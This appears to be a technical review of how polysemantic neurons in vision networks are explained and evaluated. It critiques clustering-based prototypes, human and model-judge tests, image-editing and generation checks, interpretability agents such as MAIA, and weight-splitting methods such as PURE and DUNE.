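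The formula also doesn't compare clusters with each other. If k-means splits a dog-face neuron in half and "dog face" wins by 0.07 in both halves, the word score is 0.07. A neuron with one cluster of dog faces and one of teapots gets the same score if both names win by 0.07. Gupta and Kumar say channel 1721, which responds to dog faces, has a low index because its clusters differ little in meaning. Another possible cause, given their formula, is that the class names include several dog breeds, which act as near-synonyms and shrink the gap.

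A better measure would take each cluster's best phrase and subtract the phrase's similarity to the neuron's other clusters from its similarity to that cluster. If "dog face" scores 0.31 for the dog cluster and 0.15 for the teapot cluster, the difference is 0.16. If a dog-face neuron's patches were split into two clusters, the difference would be close to 0. Adding a synonym to the list of phrases would hardly change either result.

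The null distribution for the word score is also doubtful. Gupta and Kumar propose building it either with phrases from an unrelated domain or by shuffling which text belongs to which embedding. Shuffling leaves the set of similarities unchanged, so the gap between the two highest stays the same. Using unrelated phrases changes the gap, but a real cluster may then score above the null just because the original list contains relevant words.

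Gupta and Kumar also recalculated the word scores of 200 neurons with a different CLIP text encoder. The rank correlation between the two sets was about 0.21. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, both sets would place a neuron in the same half, upper or lower, about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A high word score from one encoder is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has clearly nameable prototypes.

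### Whether people recognise the prototypes

O'Mahony and colleagues asked eight people, three of them experts, to look at the concepts the researchers had extracted from the first eight neurons of a layer. In four questions, participants had to find the one image out of five that belonged to a different concept vector. All eight chose correctly every time. In another four questions, participants said whether they agreed with a suggested label, and they agreed in 31 of 32 answers (97%). The one objection came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy".

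Guessing can't explain these results, because 32 correct guesses in a row are practically impossible with five images to choose from. People clearly saw the difference in the images they were shown. But the number of questions limits the conclusion more than the number of participants does. If only half of all such questions were easy, four randomly chosen ones would still all be easy one time in 16, and having more participants answer the same four questions would not change that.

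The intruder test was also probably easy, because the different concept came from the same neuron, and the method keeps two concepts for a neuron only if their images lie far apart. Success shows that people can see the separation the algorithm found, but not that the neuron responds to what they saw. Bolukbasi and colleagues found shared patterns even among the top sentences for random directions, so random directions would have been a useful comparison. Agreeing with a suggested label is also easier than thinking of one, and a harder test would have mixed in wrong labels.

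Paulo and Belrose ran a similar test on 56 features from a small language model and got much lower scores. They did the task themselves, choosing the one text out of five that did not activate the feature, and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their examples came from all levels of activation, and they were right 78% of the time for the highest levels. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Text may simply be harder than pictures, but scores varied so much between features that a handful of concepts can't represent a whole layer.

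Human tests are still often small because they take so long. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people initially took part in a study of two sparse-autoencoder features, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water. Writing descriptions and predicting activations took them 25 minutes on average. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) covers 60 neurons, taken in numerical order to avoid picking good ones. Screened online workers judged the explanations, but saw only those for the highest range of activations.

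### Whether example images help people predict a neuron

Recognising a theme is easier than using it to predict what a neuron will do. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as

gain = P(correct prediction with it) − P(correct prediction without it)

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well example images help people predict the activations of channels in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine with the lowest activations, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were real photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images from feature visualization, and close to 50% without examples. Participants were also faster and more confident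 with real photographs.

In a second experiment with 23 people, Borowski and colleagues varied the number of examples.

| Examples | Real photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 strongly activating | 73% | 64% |
| 9 strongly activating and 9 weakly activating | 91% | 72% |

The table suggests that a display of prototypes should include several patches from each cluster and some images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The weakly activating images help a reader rule out explanations. If they include red cars, for example, a neuron that responds to apples probably isn't responding to red alone. Experts did no better than lay people in this experiment, so a reader doesn't need training in neural networks to use such a display.

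*Exemplary Natural Images* tested the easiest version of the task, using new photographs from the two extremes of the activation range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) also tested harder versions. It collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks. In the easy version, people who saw real examples answered correctly about 80% of the time. Newer and larger networks were no easier to predict than InceptionV1.

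For two of the networks, they then took the strongly activating test images from around the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic examples. It dropped sharply with real examples, and dropped further when the test images came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder versions. A person who can match a neuron's top images to one another may therefore have little idea of what it does on images that activate it somewhat less.

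*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes a more direct test of causal understanding, in which participants predicted how hiding part of an image would change a unit's activation. Synthetic images improved their predictions, but no more than real examples did.

None of these experiments sorted the examples into clusters, so they don't show whether prototypes are easier to use than an unsorted grid. A direct test would give one group of participants the nine top images and another group three images from each of three clusters, then ask both groups about images around the 99th percentile. Borowski and colleagues noticed that difficult channels often had diverse example images, so clustering might help most with those channels.

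### Testing descriptions on all images

People can also test a description, usually by looking at the neuron's top images and judging whether the description fits them. This can't show whether the description also fits images that activate the neuron more weakly, or whether other images that match the description fail to activate it. For example, "animal" fits a grid of dog faces even if no other animal activates the neuron.

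In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across the whole range of images.

The main obstacle is that online workers make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that workers gave the wrong answer for 13% of images. If a concept occurs in one of 1,000 images, that error rate produces about 130 false reports for every real example. Even if two workers both report a concept that occurs in 1% of images, the probability that it is there is only

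0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 31%

They used this kind of calculation to combine the answers. They also showed workers more of the images that both activated the neuron and seemed to contain the concept according to SigLIP. These measures cut the estimated cost for 1,000 neuron-description pairs from $108,000 to $720.

The table gives the average correlations for 100 random neurons in each of two networks. These results don't use SigLIP to combine the answers. Linear Explanations is Oikarinen and Weng's weighted-sum method, limited here to one concept, and INVERT selects from the dataset's class labels.

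| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 |

All the correlations are low. A description with a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Workers' errors lower the figures, but Linear Explanations reached only 0.24 on ResNet-50 when SigLIP replaced the workers. The methods based on language models did not beat the simpler ones overall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because these methods look only at the highest activations and so produce descriptions that are too specific.

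The same test would work for a set of prototypes. Workers could mark whether each image matches any of the neuron's cluster names, and the researcher could compare the resulting correlation with that of the best single name. A higher correlation would show that the extra names describe the neuron's real behaviour and not just how the algorithm divided the top images.

### Models as judges

Having people judge every neuron in a large network would be far too expensive, so researchers increasingly use models instead. In Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), a program takes the same two-choice test as the participants above. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how alike two pictures look, to measure whether each new image looks more like the strongly or the weakly activating examples. The program then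 calculates its probability of choosing correctly.

The average of these probabilities for each neuron correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy, close to the maximum of 0.82 that random variation in the human data would allow. The score also predicted which untested neurons would be easy or hard for 236 new participants. This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks.

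The program uses no description of the neuron and does not identify what the pictures show. Its success suggests that people's accuracy in this task depends largely on how alike the pictures look. A high score may therefore mean that a neuron's top images look alike, even if no one has worked out what the neuron detects.

Vision-language models can also put their judgment of a neuron into words. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, showed GPT-5.4 a neuron's top 20 images with heat maps and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. They tested it on ten new images, five that strongly activated the neuron and five from the lower half of its activation range. GPT-5.4 classified 79% correctly. It still had the original 20 images, so the result doesn't show that its written description would have been enough. The test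 also resembles the easy version of the human task, and accuracy might fall with less extreme images.

In the intruder test on text, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on each feature correlated strongly with human accuracy (0.84). Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that takes less compute, which measures how close activating texts lie in the space of a small embedding model. Its correlation with human accuracy was only 0.48, so a tight cluster doesn't guarantee that people will see a common theme.

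A judge can also score well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common test for language-model features, in which a model reads a description and decides whether the marked words in a text match it. In one large collection of stored tests, the texts that should not match had more marked words, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks was right 97% of the time, while the language models were right 84% of the time. Chen did not find that this changed which features scored higher than others, but the absolute score reveals little about the description.

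Tests on images could contain similar clues, for example if the matching pictures are tight crops and the others are whole photographs. The order of the options can also matter. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which deals with a model of protein structure, a judge found the intruder 28% of the time when it was listed first and 40% when it was listed last. Shuffling the order and repeating the test with a mismatched description would expose some of these problems.

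Other choices affect whether a neuron is judged monosemantic. Dravid and colleagues varied the number of top images from 2 to 50, and GPT-5.4 labeled fewer neurons monosemantic as it was shown more images. The results began to stabilize at around 20 images. Their instructions told the model to accept any shared pattern, even one that is hard to name. A judge also needs to be told which level of detail the researcher wants because, as they point out, cats and dogs are one concept at the level of mammals and two at the level of species.

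## Testing prototypes by changing the input

People may notice the apples in a cluster of patches when the neuron responds only to their colour or to the leaves around them. More photographs of red apples on trees wouldn't reveal this, but changing only one thing in a photograph and measuring the activation again can. Making the apple green tests whether the colour matters, and replacing it with a red ball tests whether the activation depends on there being an apple.

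### Swapping patches between photographs

Gupta and Kumar tested their clusters by pasting patches from one photograph into another. They chose ten neurons from the last stage of ResNet-50 with high scores on their Polysemanticity Index. In each image, they located the patch where the neuron's activation peaked, changed the image and measured the activation at that position again.

| Change to the image | Effect on the activation |
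|---|---|
| A patch from the same cluster replaces the peak patch | Rises by 0.15 on average |
| A patch from the neuron's other cluster replaces it | Falls |
| A patch from an unrelated neuron replaces it | Falls |
| A patch from the same cluster goes into a random position | Hardly changes |
| A different region of the image changes | No comparable rise |

The 0.15 figure is relative to the neuron's typical activation range. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the clusters correspond to features the neuron is tuned to detect.

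Swapping a neuron's top patches with one another would not by itself produce this average rise. Suppose the top three patches activate the neuron at 10, 9 and 8. If each patch replaces each of the others, the gains and losses cancel out, and if only the strongest patch is replaced, the activation can only fall. The rise may occur because the original images activated the neuron less than the replacement patches did in their own photographs, or because pasting adds something the neuron responds to, such as a sharp edge. Using replacement patches with the same original activation as the peak patch would rule out the first possibility.

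The random-position control is also weak evidence for Gupta and Kumar's conclusion that the neuron is sensitive to where a feature appears. The original peak patch was still in place, so the activation there was unlikely to change. A convolutional neuron applies the same weights everywhere, so the pasted patch may well have raised the activation at its new position, where they did not measure it.

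Gupta and Kumar don't give the size of the patches they swapped. Under the paper's cropping rule, a patch from this stage is larger than the whole image, which would leave no other position to paste it and no other region to change, so they must have swapped something smaller.

### Why the other cluster's patches lowered the activation

Gupta and Kumar take the fall in activation for the other cluster as a sign that the neuron responds to one particular prototype. But both clusters consist of patches that activate the neuron strongly. Whether a neuron detects both columns and foliage or a single thing they share, replacing a column with a foliage patch should keep its activation high. The fall is unexpected in both cases, so we can't use it to determine how many things the neuron detects.

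One possible reason is that some clusters activate the neuron more strongly than others. If columns typically produce an activation of 10 and foliage 8, replacing a column with foliage lowers the activation by 2, and the opposite swap raises it by 2. An activation of 8 would still be far above that of an unrelated patch. The important comparison is therefore between the other cluster's patches and unrelated patches, but Gupta and Kumar's significance tests compare each of these with patches from the same cluster.

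The surroundings may matter as well, because a neuron this deep receives input from the whole image. The neuron might respond to foliage only when more foliage surrounds it, or a building might suppress its response to foliage. The patch might also leave out what activated the neuron, such as the sky above the trees. Finally, a foliage patch will usually clash with a photograph of columns more than another column would, so its pasted edges could affect the neuron's response more.

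Pasting foliage patches into several backgrounds would help separate these explanations. The table shows what each one predicts for the neuron's activation.

| Explanation | Foliage in a column photograph | Foliage on plain grey | Foliage in another foliage photograph | Unrelated patch in a foliage photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is enough | High | High | High | Low |
| Foliage needs its surroundings | Low | Low | High | Low |
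| Columns suppress the response to foliage | Low | High | High | Low |
| The patch leaves out the real cause | Low | Low | High | High |
| Pasted edges disturb the neuron | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The researcher should repeat the experiment with columns and foliage exchanged, and with neurons that score low on the index. Without low-scoring neurons for comparison, the swaps can't show that clusters matter more in neurons that score high.

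Even a well-designed swap can't show which property of foliage excites the neuron, because a whole patch contains everything its cluster has in common, including leaves, greenness and fine texture.

### Generating pictures from a cluster's name

A cluster's name makes a more specific claim than its patches do, and an image generator can turn it into new pictures. Describe-and-Dissect, the method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), already used synthetic images to refine its final description of a neuron. SIEVE, the method of Ji and colleagues, uses them to check the name of each cluster. It gives the name to a generator such as Stable Diffusion, which produces a different picture from each new sample of random noise. SIEVE then runs the pictures through the network and calculates

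activation rate = number of pictures with an activation above T / number of pictures

T is the activation level that the neuron exceeds on 1% of the photographs in the probing dataset.

Neuron 162, in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, got the names "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", both from images that activated it strongly. The activation rate was 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the beards. Ji and colleagues consider the first name confirmed and the second probably wrong. If the top images show curly-haired dogs that also have beards, people noticed a feature that mostly doesn't activate the neuron.

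However, 0.26 is 26 times the rate for random photographs. An image generator asked for small round beards may also produce bearded men, and those pictures reveal little about a neuron that responds to dogs. A researcher should look at the generated pictures before rejecting a name.

A high rate doesn't prove that a name is right either. Pictures of a curly dense coat may all show poodles, in which case the neuron could be responding to the coat, the poodle's face or dogs in general. Testing the neuron on pictures of smooth-haired dogs and curly woollen rugs would help to tell these apart. A name can also be too narrow and still get a perfect score, as "poodle on a beach" would for a neuron that responds to all dogs.

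Some of these problems depend on how the researcher writes the prompts. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a similar test for neurons in the monkey visual system, run on computer models that predict the neurons' responses. A language model writes 15 prompts for each hypothesis, keeping the feature that supposedly excites the neuron and varying the features it supposedly ignores. The study also tests descriptions of what suppresses a neuron. The scoring is generous, though, because the study tries several altered versions of each picture and keeps the one with the strongest predicted response. The best of 20 random pictures would on average reach about the 95th percentile.

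### Selecting names by the measure that grades them

On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE's average activation rate was 86%, about 1.5 times the 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods tested. Describe-and-Dissect reached 51%, and MILAN and Network Dissection about 45%.

Part of the gain comes from how SIEVE calculates its average. It averages the activation rates of all names, discards every name below that average, and then averages the rest. The second average is higher unless all the rates are equal. For example, if a method's rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their average is 50%, and discarding the lower half raises it to 75% even though the descriptions are the same.

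Ji and colleagues also tested SIEVE with some of its steps removed, which gives an idea of how large this effect is.

| Method | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| Full SIEVE | 86% |
| SIEVE without verification | 73% |
| SIEVE without selection, clustering or verification | 46% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 58% |

Without verification, SIEVE's lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 28 points to 15, so discarding names that fail verification accounts for nearly half of the lead. The rest may partly reflect the choice of neurons, because SIEVE drops neurons without a clear preference before it names any. Ji and colleagues don't say whether the other methods' averages cover the same neurons.

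Discarding names is still useful in practice, because a wrong description can be worse than none. But a fair comparison would apply the same rule to CLIP-Dissect's names and report how many names each method had left. The cut-off is also strict, since with an average of 73%, SIEVE would discard a name whose pictures strongly activate the neuron 70% of the time.

Ji and colleagues report that SIEVE also had a clear advantage on ViT-B/16, the vision transformer. On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, SIEVE scored 84% and CLIP-Dissect 57% with the same word list. On a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the scores fell to 75% and 43%. The generated pictures differed visibly from real satellite images in viewpoint and texture, so a correct name could fail because the generator couldn't produce the right kind of picture.

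### When one prototype is weaker

A real prototype can have a low activation rate, and so be rejected, if another prototype activates the neuron more strongly. In the earlier example, a neuron responds to 1,000 dog photographs with an average activation of 10 and to 1,000 teapot photographs with an average of 8, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the other 48,000 photographs in the dataset produce activations near 0, the top 1% of activations begins at about 10.05. If generated pictures activate the neuron as much as photographs do, 48% of the dog pictures exceed this threshold, but only 2% of the teapot pictures.

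Two other measures are kinder to the teapots. The benchmark in *CoSy* (2024) uses AUROC, here the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph. The labelling test in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* scales the average activation for a name between the lowest and highest averages for any name on the list:

score = (average for this name − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

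| Measure | Dogs | Teapots |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | 48% | 2% |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Scaled average, if dogs score highest and the lowest average is 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

AUROC works well for checking whether a second prototype is real, but it ranks good names poorly because they all score close to 1. The scaled average shows how much weaker the second prototype is, but it also depends on which other names are on the list.

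### Agents that design their own tests

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a system that runs on GPT-4V, a vision-language model. MAIA can look at the 15 images that activate a neuron most, then write short programs that generate or edit pictures and measure the neuron's activation. For example, it can compare a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, or add antelope horns to a horse. Edits like these come closest to changing one thing at a time.

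According to MAIA's instructions, a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which the model should list joined by "OR". However, the model is also supposed to update its hypotheses only if new images activate the neuron more strongly than earlier ones. A model that started with dogs and followed this rule would never add teapots, which activate the neuron less. Rott Shaham and colleagues also observed confirmation bias in MAIA. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than the top images had, then stopped experimenting and gave a description that was too specific.

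MAIA was tested on 85 artificial neurons with known answers, built from an object detector. Of these, 24 respond to either of two concepts, such as shoes or boats. Human judges found MAIA's descriptions closer to the correct answer than MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and closer than human experts' in 53%. These figures combine all types of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA found both concepts. A judge would prefer "shoes" to an irrelevant description even if the full answer was "shoes or boats". It would be more informative to count how many of the 48 concepts, two for each of these 24 neurons, each method found.

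Artificial neurons also avoid two problems that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found when evaluating agents that study larger parts of networks. An agent can reproduce a published finding from memory, so one that correctly described InceptionV1's famous cat-and-car neuron might have read about it. The expert explanation used to grade an agent may also be incomplete.

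For real neurons, Rott Shaham and colleagues generated some pictures that should activate the neuron according to a description and some that should not. In ResNet-152, with MAIA's descriptions, the average activation was 3.50 for the first set and 1.33 for the second, compared with 2.99 and 1.42 with MILAN's. Including pictures that should not activate the neuron makes this a better test than the activation rate, but a red bus is an easy negative example for a neuron that responds to masks. Near misses, such as faces without masks, would be harder.

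In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a similar check into their agent, a successor to MAIA. The agent generates some pictures that should score high and others that should score low if its conclusion is right. If the two groups' scores are too close, it looks for a better explanation. In one example, the agent had concluded that a model relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears, but the check pointed to children playing with the bears.

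Li and colleagues tested the scores of whole classifiers and detectors, not single neurons. On a neuron with two prototypes, an incomplete answer could pass the check. If a neuron responds to both dogs and teapots but the agent concludes that it detects dogs, the agent's low-scoring group will contain pictures without dogs, few of which are likely to show teapots. Clustering the top patches first would give the agent both candidates to test.

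These agents have also been unreliable. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with the newer GPT-4o, about 10 neurons in a ResNet and 20 in a vision transformer got no description on the first attempt. Open models often failed to write working code. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) had a shortened version of MAIA's instructions for local models, with a limit of 25 rounds.

### A search that settles on one concept

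*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a simpler system, shows how a search for the strongest response can neglect a second prototype. A small language model proposes a concept, and the system generates five pictures of it and records the neuron's average activation. The language model then receives the scores and proposes another concept, normally ten times.

For neuron 1255 in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the best starting concept was "pool table", which scored 0.88. In the third round, "weightlifting" scored 1.46. All seven remaining proposals were about bars, iron or weights rather than pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE focuses too narrowly on the strongest concept and can miss others.

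LINE's last step summarizes the best concepts, in this neuron's case as "table-based exercise". The summary scored only 0.66, less than either weightlifting or pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues regard it as a broader description of what the neuron has learned. The low score fits better with two separate prototypes, although the phrase is vague and may not have given the image generator enough detail. The neuron may also respond to a kind of room that gyms and pool halls share, which could be tested with pictures of a barbell outdoors and an empty games room.

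Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the named object from real photographs. Removing volcanoes from one neuron's images and steam trains from another's reduced each neuron's activation to almost zero. But the editor sometimes left part of the object or altered something else, and a change in the image's resolution could lower the activation by itself. Removing an unrelated object of similar size would show how much of the drop came from the editing itself.

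Scores also depend on the generator. LINE normally uses the same generator as the *CoSy* benchmark. When it used a different one, its average AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, which was still higher than the best earlier method's 0.84.

A high AUROC is weak evidence of how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used SigLIP to score how well each photograph in the dataset matched LINE's description. These scores had an average correlation of only about 0.05 with the neuron's activations. Imprecision in SigLIP's scores lowers this figure, but testing a neuron on generated pictures of weightlifting can't show how it responds to everything else.

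## Testing prototypes against the network's wiring

Two patches that look different can excite a neuron for the same reason, as apples and clocks do for a neuron that detects round shapes. Suppose three neurons in the layer below respond respectively to round outlines, stems and clock hands. Their outputs are 4, 5 and 0 for an apple and 4, 0 and 5 for a clock. The cosine similarity is only 0.39, so clustering these activations would probably separate apples from clocks. But if the round-shape neuron has a weight of 2 on the outline detector and 0 on the other two, its input from them is 8 for both patches, all of it from the outline detector.

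If a neuron detects two different things, different neurons in the layer below should drive it in each case. Researchers can therefore cluster patches by what caused the activation instead of by what the patches look like. This needs no outside encoder, because the causes can be computed from the network's own weights and activations.

### Assigning credit to lower neurons

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) is a method based on this idea. It assumes that each distinct thing a neuron detects has its own circuit, a set of connected neurons in earlier layers, and that a polysemantic neuron is where several circuits meet.

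To find the circuit behind one activation, they use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the activation among the neurons that produced it:

credit for a lower neuron = (its weighted input / sum of all weighted inputs) × credit of the upper neuron

The upper neuron starts with credit equal to its activation. For example, the car neuron's activation of 6 came from the wheel detector, which contributed 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the window detector, which contributed 0.8 × 5 = 4. The wheel detector therefore gets 2/6 of the credit, which is 2, and the window detector gets 4. If a fur detector with a weight of −0.6 had also been active at 5, it would have received a credit of −3 for lowering the car neuron's activation. The window detector's credit can then pass down to its own inputs in the same way, layer by layer, down to the pixels. If a lower neuron receives credit from several upper neurons,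 its total credit is the sum.

Dreyer and colleagues follow the credit down to the pixels only to crop the images. For the clustering they stop one layer down, where the calculation reduces to

credit = lower neuron's activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the upper neuron's activation changes with the lower neuron's. If the upper neuron is an active ReLU and takes the lower neuron as a direct input, the gradient is the weight between them.

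Each of the neuron's 100 most activating images now has a list of credits, one for each neuron in the layer below. K-means groups these lists, usually into two clusters. Each cluster's centre defines a "virtual" neuron, but the network itself doesn't change. When a new image activates the original neuron, PURE calculates the image's credits and assigns it to the nearest centre.

In ResNet-50, clustering split neuron 2's patches into hairy dogs and mazes, and neuron 1381's into printed letters and orcas. Neuron 141 seemed to respond to three things, and clustering could not separate them properly because the number of clusters was fixed at two.

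### Credits against activations

Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE with O'Mahony and colleagues' approach of clustering the layer's activations. They tested both methods on the second-to-last layers of ResNet-34, which has 512 neurons there, and ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which have 2,048 each. For each clustering, they cropped the images to the part that mattered to the neuron and measured the distances between the crops in CLIP's embedding space. If the clusters are good, crops should be close to others in the same cluster and far from those in other clusters.

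PURE did better than activation clustering in all three networks, at every cluster count from two to five. In ResNet-101, it did nearly as well as clustering the crops with DINOv2, which served as a near-ideal standard for visual similarity. Distances between credits also correlated more closely with CLIP's distances than distances between activations did, over the top 50 images of every neuron in the layer.

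An example from ResNet-101 suggests why. Neuron 1028 responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its images also contain aeroplanes or boats, which have little to do with this neuron. They change the layer's activations but mostly don't affect the credits.

PURE's advantage may come partly from using the relevant region of the image rather than from using causal information. Credits depend mainly on the region that excites the neuron, while the activations cover the whole image. A fairer comparison would cluster the activations at the position where the neuron responds most strongly.

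Increasing the number of clusters brought the images within each cluster closer together, but it often brought the clusters themselves closer too. Dreyer and colleagues read this as a sign that most neurons are fairly monosemantic. But the same thing can happen with a neuron whose patches form two clear groups. For example, patches at 0, 1, 10 and 11 form two clusters with an average distance of 10 between them. Treating each patch as its own cluster lowers that average to 7, because the short distances within the old clusters now count as distances between clusters.

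### Turning virtual neurons into real ones

A virtual neuron only sorts images and has no weights of its own, so researchers can't switch it off or run feature visualization on it. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the network itself in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They looked for channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 that matter to at least two ImageNet classes, and averaged each channel's credits over the training images of each class. They counted a channel as polysemantic if the averages for the two classes had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

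Channel 1660 matters for both the digital clock and cauliflower classes, and the similarity between its two lists of credits is 0.47. Hesse and colleagues replaced the channel with two copies, one for each class, and deleted from each copy the connections that mainly served the other class. Both copies still contained the connections that served neither class in particular, so they subtracted a third copy with only those connections to avoid counting them twice.

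They ran the same procedure on every channel in the layer that met their definition and tested the copies on validation images. On images of its own class, a copy reached 114% or 125% of the original channel's activation on average. On images of the other class, it was almost inactive, falling slightly below zero to −9% or −21%.

The clean separation is less surprising than it looks, because the procedure selects channels whose inputs differ between two classes and then cuts those inputs. The separation does show that the difference carries over to new photographs. Hesse and colleagues picked the cut-off of 0.5 by hand, because almost all pairs of classes below it were far apart in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. That supports a link between wiring and meaning, but two ImageNet classes picked at random are usually far apart in WordNet too.

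### How DUNE splits a neuron

DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, needs no class labels and no subtracted copy. It describes each patch by a contribution vector, which multiplies every incoming weight by the matching activation in the previous layer:

contribution vector = (w₁x₁, w₂x₂, …, wₙxₙ)

These numbers and the neuron's constant, b, add up to exactly what goes into the nonlinearity. DUNE then scales each vector to a length of 1, so a weak response and a strong one with the same causes get the same vector. HDBSCAN groups the vectors, and each group's weighted average becomes its representative.

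Consider a neuron that responds to dogs and teapots and has four inputs. Its constant is −1. On a typical dog patch the inputs' activations are 3, 0, 3 and 2, and on a typical teapot patch they are 0, 2, 2 and 3.

| Input | Weight | Contribution, dog | Contribution, teapot | Weight in dog part | Weight in teapot part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Spout | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
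| Curved outline | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shine | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both patches give the neuron a total of 11 − 1 = 10. Both contribution vectors have a length of 7, so dividing by 7 scales them to about (0.86, 0, 0.43, 0.29) and (0, 0.86, 0.29, 0.43). Their cosine similarity is 0.24, compared with 0.62 for the unweighted activations. The weights make the two patches less similar because the neuron depends heavily on fur and spouts.

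DUNE next decides who gets each input. One cluster, or a group of clusters, wins an input if

margin × smallest contribution inside the group > largest contribution outside it

where the margin lies between 0 and 1, and contributions count by size, whether positive or negative. With a margin of 0.5, dogs win the fur input because 0.5 × 0.86 is more than 0, and teapots win the spout input in the same way. Nobody wins the curved outline, because 0.5 × 0.43 is less than 0.29. DUNE divides the weight of such an input equally among all the clusters, which gives the last two columns of the table. With three clusters and contributions of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the first two would win the input together and get half of its weight each.

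The constant is divided in proportion to the average share of the weights, here −0.5 for each part. The parts then respond as follows:

| Patch | Dog part | Teapot part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Teapot | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The sum matches the original neuron on every input, including these two patches, because the parts' weights add up to the original weights. DUNE adds the parts together before the next step of the network, so the network's output stays the same apart from rounding.

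A margin of 0.8 would give the curved outline to dogs and the shine to teapots. The parts would then respond with 8.5 and 1.5, which is a cleaner separation, but it would depend partly on small differences between 3 and 2. DUNE tries 20 margins for each neuron and keeps the one that best separates its clusters.

The choice of margin matters little. When Bağcı and colleagues used a single margin for all neurons, the coherence of the new neurons' top images stayed between 62 and 65 out of 100 for every margin from 0.05 to 0.95. It dropped to 50 at a margin of 1, where even the smallest difference assigns an input to one cluster. At 0.05, a winning contribution must be more than 20 times as large as the losing ones, so most of the separation probably comes from inputs that some clusters hardly use.

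### Results on DINOv2

Bağcı and colleagues ran their main experiment on the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer. That layer has 768 neurons, each with 3,072 inputs. DUNE produced about eight parts per neuron, and the other methods had similar numbers of features. Splitting the layer took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor.

| Measure | Original neurons | DUNE | Best other method |
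|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the top 100 images, in the layer's own activations | 36.2 | 64.9 | 56.9 |
| Prediction of activation from one concept | 10.5 | 34.1 | 33.0 |
| Win rate with model judges | 42.8% | 66.9% | 78.1% |
| Similarity of the top 30 images, in CLIP | 59.9 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The second measure is the average correlation, multiplied by 100, between a part's real activations on new images and those predicted from a single named concept. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in activation, compared with about 1% for the original neurons. This measure covers the whole range of activations, so DUNE's gain is not limited to the top images.

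For the third measure, three vision-language models chose the more coherent of two grids by majority vote, with each grid showing nine top images from a different method. The researchers showed every pair twice with the sides swapped. Only Semi-NMF, which rebuilds the layer's activations from a set of learned patterns, had a higher win rate than DUNE. However, putting Semi-NMF's approximation back into the network cut classification accuracy from 84.3% to 78.3%, while DUNE left it unchanged.

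However, perfect accuracy is not evidence that the clusters are right. Any division of the weights, even a random one, preserves the network's output as long as the parts add up to the original weights.

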